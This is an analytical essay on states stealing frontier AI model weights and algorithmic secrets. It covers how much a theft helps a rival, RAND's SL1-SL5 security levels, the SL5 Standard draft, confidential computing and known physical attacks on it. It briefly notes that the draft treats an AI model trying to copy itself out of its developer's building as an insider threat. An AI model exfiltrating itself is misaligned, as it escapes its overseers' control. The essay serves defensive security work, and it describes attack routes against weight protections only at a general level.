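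The weights also reveal little about how to build a better model. Banerjee writes that a thief can learn the architecture from them, but not the training data, the settings or the many things the developer tried that did not work. But if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, he adds, the thief could ask the model about them.

A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model, though a single copy needs few. The 3.6-terabyte model assumed for GPT-4 would fit into the memory of 26 Nvidia H200 chips (141 gigabytes each), with little room left for working data. That would be enough for a team of hackers. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies as research assistants, takes far more. The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end computing power for AI and China 14 per cent, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by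 Just Security. Anthropic, in a post about AI leadership in 2028, calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing AI. The company uses this to argue for export controls, but the claim also implies that a thief without many chips gets much less out of a stolen model.

Today's models may be less useful for research than METR's finding at Anthropic suggests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models do better where a computer can check the result, as in programming. A rival with good researchers could supply the judgement the models lack, so a stolen research model would probably help China much more than it would help a country with no serious AI industry.

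Banerjee agrees that an unreleased model that sped up research several times over would be well worth stealing, and could help a lagging country leap ahead. The remaining disagreement is about how much research a stolen model can do for someone with fewer chips.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates given in months put the American lead over China at between six and nine. Volz and Metz (2026) report in the *New York Times* article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put it at around six months, and they call chips the one undeniable American advantage. Just Security gives an average of about seven months since 2023, and CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap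 to as much as nine months.

Estimates in per cent make the race look much closer. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation that Chinese models trailed US ones by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous twelve months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent.

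A small percentage and a lag of several months can both be correct, because the percentage depends heavily on which tests one chooses. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much:

| Tests | GPT-5.5, average score | DeepSeek V4 Pro, average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 98 per cent | 96 per cent | 2 points |
| Hacking, translating programs between languages, abstract puzzles | 76 per cent | 41 per cent | 35 points |

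Both models have nearly run out of marks to gain in the mathematics contests, so those tests can no longer separate them.

CAISI gets around this by treating the models like pupils who sit the same exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and chooses the values that best fit the results, on the assumption that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The eight-month lag comes from comparing the trends in the best Chinese and the best American models.

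DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight, even though it comes from an American agency, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and used some questions that developers could not have trained on.

The gap also varies by skill. In a British and American study of hacking ability in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A state that wanted a model for hacking would therefore gain more from a theft than the general comparisons suggest.

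These estimates may understate what a spy could gain, because they compare public models, and a spy inside a laboratory might take an unreleased one. They may also already reflect some gains from past copying. If distillation shortens development as much as the American agencies say, China's labs would be further behind without it. Anthropic says they have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*, an Associated Press report.

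### What six months are worth: an illustration

Suppose a rival is seven months behind the leader, steals the leader's new model on the day of its launch and needs one month to get it running. Without the theft, it would have built an equally good model seven months after the launch. The theft therefore gets it a model of that quality six months sooner.

To see what six months mean in practice, one can use METR's measure of progress, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Six months of progress then multiplies the length of task by

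2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

So the rival's best model can suddenly handle tasks about three times as long. But it gains those six months only once, and the advantage shrinks as its own work catches up with the stolen model:

| Months after launch | Leader's lead without a theft | Leader's lead after a theft | Task length of rival's best model, compared with no theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 months | The same |
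| 1 | 7 months | 1 month | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 7 months | 4 months | 1.8 times |
| 7 | 7 months | 7 months | The same |

This is an illustration and not a forecast. It assumes that both sides improve smoothly, whereas real models arrive in jumps, and that the rival carries on with its own research as before. Changing the assumptions changes the result a good deal:

| What changes | Largest gain | Task length at that point | Lasting gain |
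|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 3.2 times | None |
| The rival steals the model three months before launch | 9 months | 5.7 times | None |
| A chip shortage delays use until month three | 4 months | 2.2 times | None |
| The rival steals a new model every three months | 6 months | 3.2 times | 4.5 months on average, while the thefts continue |
| The stolen model doubles the pace of the rival's research | 6 months | 3.2 times | 3 months |

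#### Repeated theft

If the rival steals a new model every three months, it is one month behind when it starts to use each one and four months behind just before it gets the next. It averages 2.5 months behind instead of seven, but it can never overtake the leader this way. It also has to keep breaking into the leader's systems. The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* doubt that they could, and Banerjee also expects developers to tighten security after a theft, although he would not be surprised if attackers got many chances.

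#### A shortage of chips

A shortage of chips delays the rival's first use of the model and also limits how many copies it can run. According to the Federal Reserve's figures, China has less than a fifth of America's high-end computing power. If each country devoted the same share of its chips to the same model, China could run fewer than one copy for every five in America. Each copy would be just as capable, so having fewer would matter little for a single hacking operation but a great deal for an economy or a large research programme.

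#### Faster research

If the stolen model helps the rival's own researchers, some of the gain lasts. In the first month the rival is still six months of work away from building an equal model itself. If its research then goes *m* times as fast, it needs only 6 ÷ *m* months, which saves

6 − 6 ÷ m months

With *m* = 2, the overall effect worked out above for Agent-2, the rival saves three months, and the leader's lead settles at four months instead of seven. With *m* = 1.25, as for Agent-1, the saving is 1.2 months. (The sum assumes that the rival's own model would bring the same speed-up once it became as good as the stolen one.)

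*m* is probably lower for China than the two that METR found for Anthropic. METR compared Anthropic with its own past and did not attribute all of the increase to AI. Chinese laboratories also have good models already, so a stolen model would replace a fairly capable assistant. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and AI cannot supply those, so a chip shortage could reduce the lasting gain from three months to one or less.

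#### How solid is the threefold figure?

The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. The estimates of the horizons themselves were much less certain. He also could not rule out that METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

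A bigger doubt is whether the test tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimated length was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If Naam is right, a six-month lead makes less than a threefold difference in real research, though it still helps.

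### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

Nobody can yet measure how much a country gains by stealing a frontier model. The closest evidence on state espionage comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) studied a database from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, that survived the regime's collapse by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of information that informants abroad supplied between 1970 and 1989, each with the date, the source's code name and keywords describing the contents.

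The two economists used the keywords to assign each piece to one or more industries. They calculated each industry's total factor productivity, roughly how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They then tested whether East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in the industries that had received more stolen information, allowing for each side's research and for how far behind the industry had been at the start.

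The Stasi might have favoured industries that were about to improve anyway. To account for this, Glitz and Meyersson reran the analysis using only informants already in place at the start, and again using cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. They also found that the stolen information had no effect on West Germany's gap with other developed countries, as one would expect if East Germany had not shared it.

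Glitz and Meyersson estimate that a large increase in stolen information (one standard deviation) narrowed an industry's productivity gap with West Germany by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, gives the figure as 7.3. The final version of the paper, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), concludes that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was, say, 50 per cent of the West German level, it would otherwise have been about 43 per cent. Spread over twenty years, that is a gain of roughly 0.7 per cent a year, which was useful but far too small for East Germany to catch up.

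A relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit. Industries already close to the West German level gained the most from what they received, but the large volume of theft also helped electronics, which was far behind. According to the 2017 version, the gap in electronics was 416 per cent in 1989 and would have been 562 per cent without espionage.

#### The cost to East German research

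East German industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, which suggests that it replaced some of the country's own research. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, calls espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". The historian Kristie Macrakis goes further and considers the programme a failure in the end, because the secrecy of spying conflicts with the openness that science requires. Her main example is a one-megabit memory chip. East Germany showed off samples in 1988 but never mass-produced it.

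Another historian, Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, doubts that the Stasi's spying was as economically valuable as people think. He follows the career of one of its most capable agents, Gerhardt Ronneberger, and argues that the Stasi was better at observing things than at understanding them. One career cannot overturn a result based on nearly 190,000 items, but it illustrates that someone has to understand stolen information before it can be used. The statistical result has its own weakness, because it relies on production figures from a planned economy in which prices meant little.

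#### Does it apply to AI?

China's AI laboratories are much closer to the leaders than East German electronics firms were, so the study's findings suggest they should gain more from each theft. But East Germany was under a trade embargo and had few other ways to learn from the West. Chinese researchers read published papers, download open-weight models and hire people who have worked abroad, so stolen information adds less to what they already have.

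The loss of domestic research is the part of the Stasi evidence least certain to apply to AI. A laboratory that could count on stealing every new American model might well neglect training its own, and would then struggle when the thefts stopped. But a stolen model, unlike the documents in the Stasi's files, can do some research itself, so it might add to a country's research instead of replacing it.

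The study suggests that steady espionage by a capable state gives it a modest advantage, mostly by slowing its decline relative to the leader. It offers no evidence that a single theft can change who leads, but it did not measure any theft comparable to that of an AI model that can do research.

### Are algorithmic secrets a bigger prize than weights?

The illustration treats the theft of weights as a one-time gain, but the gain from an algorithmic secret can keep growing. Suppose that a stolen training method makes the rival's progress 10 per cent faster, an invented figure. After a month, the rival has gained only three days from the method, compared with six months from the stolen weights. The advantage from the weights then shrinks while that from the method grows, and after about six and a half months the method is worth more. After a year, the rival has gained 1.2 months from the method.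 If other laboratories publish the same method at that point, the advantage stops growing, but the rival keeps what it has gained.

A method that saves computing power would be especially valuable to a country short of chips. If it halved the computing power needed to train a model, it would help China's training runs as much as doubling the number of chips assigned to them.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests it considers such secrets valuable. Before METR published its assessment, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk and withheld mostly the details behind them. But companies have many reasons to keep their research private, so this is weak evidence of how much a rival would gain.

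In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies and gain almost nothing, because Russia has no major AI project of its own. Chinese spies in the same story have been collecting such secrets for years. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably already stolen many of its secrets, in which case a thief would rarely have to choose between the two.

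Good algorithmic secrets are probably more valuable than weights over several years to a state with its own chips and researchers. Weights are more valuable to a state that wants to use a model now, and only weights are useful to a state that cannot train a leading model. As models do more of the research, weights become more valuable relative to secrets, because a stolen model could then help the thief find methods that nobody had stolen. Thiergart and colleagues want the strongest protection for both.

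### What would settle the argument

Both sides can accept that a stolen model helps a rival for some months, but they disagree about how much of the benefit lasts. The best evidence would be the quality of the models that the rival trains for itself after a theft. If those models were soon seven months behind again, the theft would have given it only a temporary advantage. If they stayed three or four months behind, with no large increase in the rival's supply of chips, the stolen model would have sped up its research. But outsiders could use this evidence only if they knew about the theft, which an intelligence service would try to hide.

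A laboratory could get much of the answer without waiting for a theft. It could give half of its research teams its newest model and the other half the model it was using seven months earlier, give both groups the same number of chips, and compare their progress over several months. If the teams with the newer model worked 10 per cent faster, the formula above would put a thief's lasting gain at about two weeks. If they worked twice as fast, the gain would be three months. Each further theft could add to the gain.

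## Security designed to withstand states

If stealing a model can give a rival a six-month boost, a developer has good reason to spend heavily on preventing theft, and how much it should spend depends on who the thief might be. In its 2024 study, RAND matched five classes of attacker to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and listed the measures its experts thought a company would need at each level. RAND offers the lists as a guide for security teams, not as a pass-or-fail standard.

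### RAND's five levels

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a record of who opens them, a second login step, updates within about two weeks | No number set |
| SL2 | Capable lone hackers | Weights on servers only, a log of sensitive actions that nobody can edit, hardware login keys, tests by outside experts | No number set |
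| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A few central stores, no direct reading of the weights, two approvals for sensitive code, background checks | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by intelligence services | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, simple special-purpose chips at every connection | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A fully isolated network or sealed devices, armed guards, nobody alone with the machines | 8 |

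SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of basic security practices. The most useful step at SL2 is to keep track of every copy of the weights, because a company can't protect copies it has lost track of. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

At SL3, even people who work on the weights can no longer read them directly. Researchers adjust the model through functions that the security team has checked. Those who need to run their own code do so on a server with limited output, and those who need more freedom work in a closed room with no outside connections. The security team has to check each function thoroughly, because even one that returns a single weight could expose the whole model if someone ran it a trillion times. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full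 access to the weights, so a company at SL3 would have to replace it or confine it to the closed room.

RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code with limited output, 50 work in the closed room and 20 make copies. Some of its experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number of people with access to the "low tens", while others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

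SL4 is designed on the assumption that a state can break ordinary software, so data enters and leaves through chips that can do only a few simple things. Any change to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve one overnight. The company must vet its investors and employ about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level hacking. The security staff must be able to overrule product managers.

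For SL5, RAND lets the company either keep the weights on a completely isolated network or put them in a sealed device modelled on the hardware security modules that protect the internet's most important signing keys. Such a module signs documents with its key without revealing it. The AI version would accept prompts and return answers but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND's specification also mistakenly calls for a casing that meets "Security Level 6" of an American standard that has only four levels.

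#### Why the layers double

RAND counts a layer of defence as independent only if it should hold even after an attacker has defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. The required number of independent layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again to SL5 because states have many unpublished ways to break in.

Suppose an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer. The middle column below is for independent layers. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance that something defeats all of them at once, such as a corrupt administrator or a flaw in a chip they all use.

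| Layers | Attacker's chance if the layers are independent | With a 5 per cent shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 4 | 6 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 8 | 0.4 per cent | 5 per cent |

These figures are invented, but they show why counting layers isn't enough. With a shared weakness, going from four layers to eight only halves the risk, and almost all the remaining risk comes from that weakness. A company with four layers might do better to look for weaknesses the layers share than to add four more.

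#### Could a company reach SL5?

RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It thought no company could use off-the-shelf products and standard methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security agencies.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed only on the details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5, where opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most disputed measures were those that would slow down work or change a company's culture. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that a company needs modern, well-run basic security before anything else will work, and that confidential computing is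 the right next step.

Developers were well short of SL5 a year after RAND's study. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies, which do not publish such assessments.

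### The SL5 Standard

The task force published version 0.1 of its SL5 Standard in March 2026. The standard is meant to enable laboratories to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrate on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leave many ordinary measures to later versions. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though not all contributors necessarily endorse the whole draft.

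The draft assumes an attacker from RAND's top class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It covers sabotage as well as theft, and it treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider. It does not yet include measures specific to such a model, but many of the defences against spies would also help contain one.

#### A network within a network

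The developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. This network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need to read them. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write programs there interactively. Researchers and AI models can try new code more freely in confined environments elsewhere on the network. Hardware caps how much data can leave each enclave, so the weights should stay inside even if nobody notices an intruder.

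The air-gapped network can connect several of the company's sites. Where a connection leaves a site, the company installs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. This follows an NSA rule for classified data. If one supplier has made a mistake or secretly weakened its product, an eavesdropper still has to get past the other device.

The network has no systems that the public can reach, so a developer that releases a model has to put at least one copy somewhere less isolated, where a spy can try to steal it. SL5 as drafted is therefore mainly for models that a company uses internally, such as one that automates its research, and for new models before their release.

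#### Buildings, staff and suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on those American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require them. The room blocks sound and radio signals, and filters on the power supply stop outsiders from learning what the machines are doing from the electricity they draw. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

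The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The drafters are not sure that every rack needs this much shielding when the building is already shielded.

The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a long background form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve any critical operation on the weights.

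The company keeps a list of its suppliers, ranks them by how much harm each could do, and requires them to pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors. It X-rays important components and checks for counterfeits. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, it tests a sample, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code. The draft recommends that developers involve chipmakers while a chip is being designed, because such protections can't be added after it is made.

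Training data counts as a supply too, since someone could plant text that makes a model misbehave. The company must keep new data in a separate area until it has screened it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available screening method can stop a sophisticated attacker, so this part of the draft depends on research that may not succeed.

#### Can a developer still train across several sites?

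The largest training runs may need more electricity than one site can supply, and Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres as early as 2023. The SL5 draft makes training across sites very hard, because it requires each weight enclave to be in a single building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted drives.

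Training across sites involves a lot of such data. Each site works through different examples and calculates how the weights should change, and the sites then combine their results so that they all continue with the same model. A full set of changes is about as large as the weights. For the GPT-4-sized model, with 3.6 terabytes of weights, and an assumed 20 seconds per training step, each site would have to send:

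86,400 seconds a day ÷ 20 = 4,320 steps a day

4,320 × 3.6 terabytes ≈ 15,600 terabytes a day

A courier can carry 3.6 terabytes easily, but not 4,320 times a day. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a method that lets sites combine their results only about every 500 steps, which would mean about nine exchanges a day in this example. But the researchers tested it on much smaller models, and a courier who comes once a day would still be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily deliveries might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time attempting tasks and the weights change less often.

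The drafters would relax the rule if someone showed that several encryption devices in a row protect a long-distance link against a state. They list this among their main open questions and invite evidence. The answer matters a great deal commercially, because a developer limited to training at one site might have to train a smaller model or get a much larger power connection.

### RAND's design for running finished models

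RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 data center that only runs models trained elsewhere. Securing it is an easier problem because its software rarely needs to change, no researchers need to experiment on the weights, and the sites do not have to exchange terabytes of training results.

The design divides the data centre into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A simple data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The sensor can't send light back, whatever software an attacker installs. A service that answers questions needs one path in and another out, so diodes alone don't prevent theft. But they remove the two-way connection that an intruder would normally use to explore a network, and leave defenders with a single outgoing path to limit and inspect.

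RAND also wants formal proofs for the most important components and for the rules the separate parts use to communicate. A formal proof shows mathematically that a design follows its specification for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test tries only some inputs. Such proofs are practical only for simple designs, which is one reason RAND leaves out every feature the building does not need. They also do not cover threats missing from the specification, such as a guard who takes a bribe.

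RAND says that such a data centre "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This is much more optimistic than its 2024 statement that SL5 was impossible, but the new claim covers one specialised building, not a whole AI company. The claim is also only about a design. RAND recommends a detailed design and a prototype as the next steps, and only attacks on a working prototype could show whether the data centre meets SL5.

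The building would have few connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so it would not suit a popular chatbot or a laboratory that changes its models every week. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency that wants a model to analyse secret reports could accept these limits, since it already works under similar ones. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether anyone could run models at SL5, and the design is a partial answer.

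### Confidential computing

Companies have long been able to encrypt weights on a drive or on their way through a network. But a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, so an intruder who controls the server can wait and copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by creating a protected area, or trusted execution environment, that even the server's administrator can't look into. In a typical arrangement:

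1. The developer sends encrypted weights to the server.
2. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. It sends the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and the software is an approved version.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and sends out only answers.

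The chip's signed report, called an attestation, lets each party confirm that the software will not copy or leak the data, according to Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguishes between using confidential computing to keep a customer's prompts from the company that runs the service and using it to keep the weights from whoever controls the hardware. The software needs different restrictions for each use, because a system that protects prompts perfectly might still let an engineer download the model.

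*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks security projects with help from more than twenty experts from industry, government and civil society. It places confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights, much like the sealed device RAND had called for, eighth. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories. They disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations.

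#### Where current chips fall short

RAND set conditions for using confidential computing to protect weights. The decryption key must never leave the protected area, the chip must run only code that auditors have approved, and the hardware must resist physical attack. In 2024, no AI chip met the last condition.

Nvidia's chips have improved since then, but Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. Nvidia pairs its AI chips with a protected area on the server's ordinary processor to keep the machine's operator from seeing the weights. Even on Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checks depend partly on that processor, which usually comes from Intel or AMD, so an attacker who defeats it also removes part of the AI chip's protection. Vendors also still don't promise that their commercial products will stop physical attacks.

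A subtler weakness is that operations that are harmless individually can be combined to steal the weights. One approved program might copy a block of memory, another might convert it to text, and a third might send text to a user. An attacker who can choose the order could use all three to send out the weights. Designers could make the chip accept only approved sequences of operations, or combine the operations into larger programs and check that these can't leak anything. The SL5 draft lists both approaches as promising, but nobody has yet shown that they are practical for all the work a laboratory does.

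According to *CloakLM* (2026), confidential computing protects data as it moves through the system but does little to stop someone who can read the AI chip's memory from reconstructing the model. The paper proposes disguising how the weights are arranged in that memory. This might slow a thief down, but encrypting the memory would be safer.

Support for confidential computing also varies between manufacturers. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, Google's AI chips did not yet support it, although Anthropic runs its models on them as well as on chips from Amazon and Nvidia. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so good protection on one manufacturer's chips is of limited use if the same model also runs on another manufacturer's chips that lack it.

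#### Physical attacks since 2025

In the autumn of 2025, three separate projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed how much the exclusion of physical attacks matters. University teams in Europe and the United States placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, which let them watch or manipulate the encrypted data passing between the two. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others, all within an amateur's budget on RAND's scale.

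To save time, the processors encrypted the same data at the same memory address the same way every time, so the teams could learn information from patterns in the encrypted data without breaking the encryption algorithms. With TEE.fail, the researchers recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. On AMD machines, they recovered other signing keys from inside a protected area. They also showed that an attacker could use the Intel attestation keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the processor. Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

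A thief could extract an attestation key from a server he owns and use it to make an unprotected machine look genuine. A developer's key service that checked only the attestation might then send him the key that decrypts the weights. He would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key service. The developer could stop him by also checking that the machine is one of its own. None of the teams stole a commercial model.

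Despite these attacks, confidential computing still protects against an intruder who has taken over the server's software remotely, a far more common problem than a spy with a circuit board. But against states it works only in a building that keeps such spies out, so it depends on the guards, locked rooms and supplier checks of SL5.

### What high security costs

No public estimate covers the full cost of SL5. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that the data centres used for the next frontier models hold an unprecedented concentration of value, which would justify unusual spending. Salaries are unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each of the 100 security staff in RAND's description of SL4 cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $50 million a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions it takes to develop one leading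 system. Special buildings and chips would cost much more, particularly if a company had to replace data centres it had just finished.

Slower research could be more expensive still. The illustration of a stolen model that doubled the pace of a rival's research put the lasting gain at three months. Suppose that strong security prevents such a theft, which would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of happening each year:

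0.5 × 3 months = 1.5 months of lead saved a year

1.5 ÷ 12 = 12.5 per cent

A developer that cared only about its lead over that rival should accept the security if it slowed research by less than 12.5 per cent. If the stolen model made the rival only 1.25 times as fast, the limit would be 5 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model without safeguards could do, which would justify a larger slowdown.

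A company may disagree, because it alone bears the delay to its research, while much of the benefit goes to its country or to the public. Domestic competitors might also overtake it while it waits for approvals, so it is doubtful that any developer will adopt SL5 alone, even if it would be worthwhile for all of them to adopt it together.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel five-level scale for these secrets. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, meaning each researcher learns only what their own work requires. Thiergart warned in her talk that the extreme form common in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Both are probably right. A laboratory can lock up its weights and still let its researchers talk to one another, but it can't protect its algorithmic secrets without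 restricting those conversations.

### Vetting without a government

A private employer can ask an applicant about foreign contacts and interview the applicant's friends, but it can't consult an intelligence agency's files. American law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, whose reliability is doubtful. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-level system the best that a private company can do and leave open whether it is good enough. They ask whether a building inspection gives much assurance when the company's own security chief signs the approval, as the draft allows, and whether a company can legally monitor its staff closely enough in California or Illinois.

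Government clearances would solve some of these problems, but Thiergart said that the American process was too slow for the industry and that a very high proportion of the laboratories' technical staff were not American citizens. Many would struggle to get a clearance, and the laboratories could not easily replace them. She wanted new kinds of checks for anyone willing to work for the American side. Gekker and colleagues also list vetting designed for AI work among their priorities, along with public money for security that companies can't justify commercially.

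People with security clearances can still steal secrets. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took the NSA's documents, and so did Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than twenty years. Better vetting would lower the risk from each employee, but developers would still need to require two people to be present and keep the weights unreadable to stop the few whom vetting misses.

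Data centres also depend on outsiders for equipment. IAPS wants the American government to discourage them from buying parts from China. Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so companies would have to rely on inspections and on defences that still work if a part is compromised.

### Would it stop a top-priority operation?

Two past breaches lend some support to the pessimists among RAND's experts. American and Israeli intelligence services are widely believed to have got the Stuxnet malware into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which a CIA programmer had taken. The plant and the CIA both had strong reasons to protect themselves and far more security experience than an AI company.

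But these cases are a poor guide to the theft of weights. A weight thief has to get terabytes out of a network, whereas Stuxnet's operators had to get a small program in. The CIA's stolen tools were also much smaller than a frontier model, and the agency's investigators later found that its security had been lax. An air gap and a hardware limit on outgoing data should work better against the theft of a very large file than against sabotage or the theft of a training method.

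Model weights also need the strongest protection only until a freely available model catches up. If that takes about eight months, as it did for DeepSeek's model to catch up with GPT-5, a defence that a state could eventually defeat may still be good enough. For example, if better security cut a state's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent a year, its chance over eight months would fall from 37 to 14 per cent. These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones.

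The more extreme positions among RAND's experts therefore both look too simple. SL3 is unlikely to stop every state, because it allows ordinary network connections and relies on software that states regularly break. The claim that no defence could even be a serious obstacle leaves out the size of the file and the time the attacker needs. SL5 would probably force a state to use slower, riskier methods, such as recruiting several insiders at once, though some states would still try. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage above every technical measure, so they evidently did not expect technical measures to be enough.

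### Weaknesses in the encryption itself

The SL5 draft relies on encryption to protect weights on drives, data on cables and the identity of chips. These protections depend on the algorithms being sound. A mathematical flaw in one would affect every device that uses it, however carefully the supplier built the device.

Such a flaw could defeat the draft's rule about encryption devices. Two suppliers are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, but the rule does not require their devices to use different algorithms. If both used an algorithm with the same mathematical flaw, an attacker who could exploit it would get through both.

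An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a method becomes available. Weights might be out of date by then, but training methods could stay useful for longer. The draft's guarded cable routes make recording harder near the company's buildings, but a company can't guard every kilometre of a line between distant cities.

Attestation and code signing depend on cryptography too. If an attacker could forge the signatures, an AI chip might accept malicious software as approved, or a key-management service might accept the attacker's machine as genuine. Guards, shielded walls and a hardware cap on outgoing data would still work, because none of them depends on cryptography.

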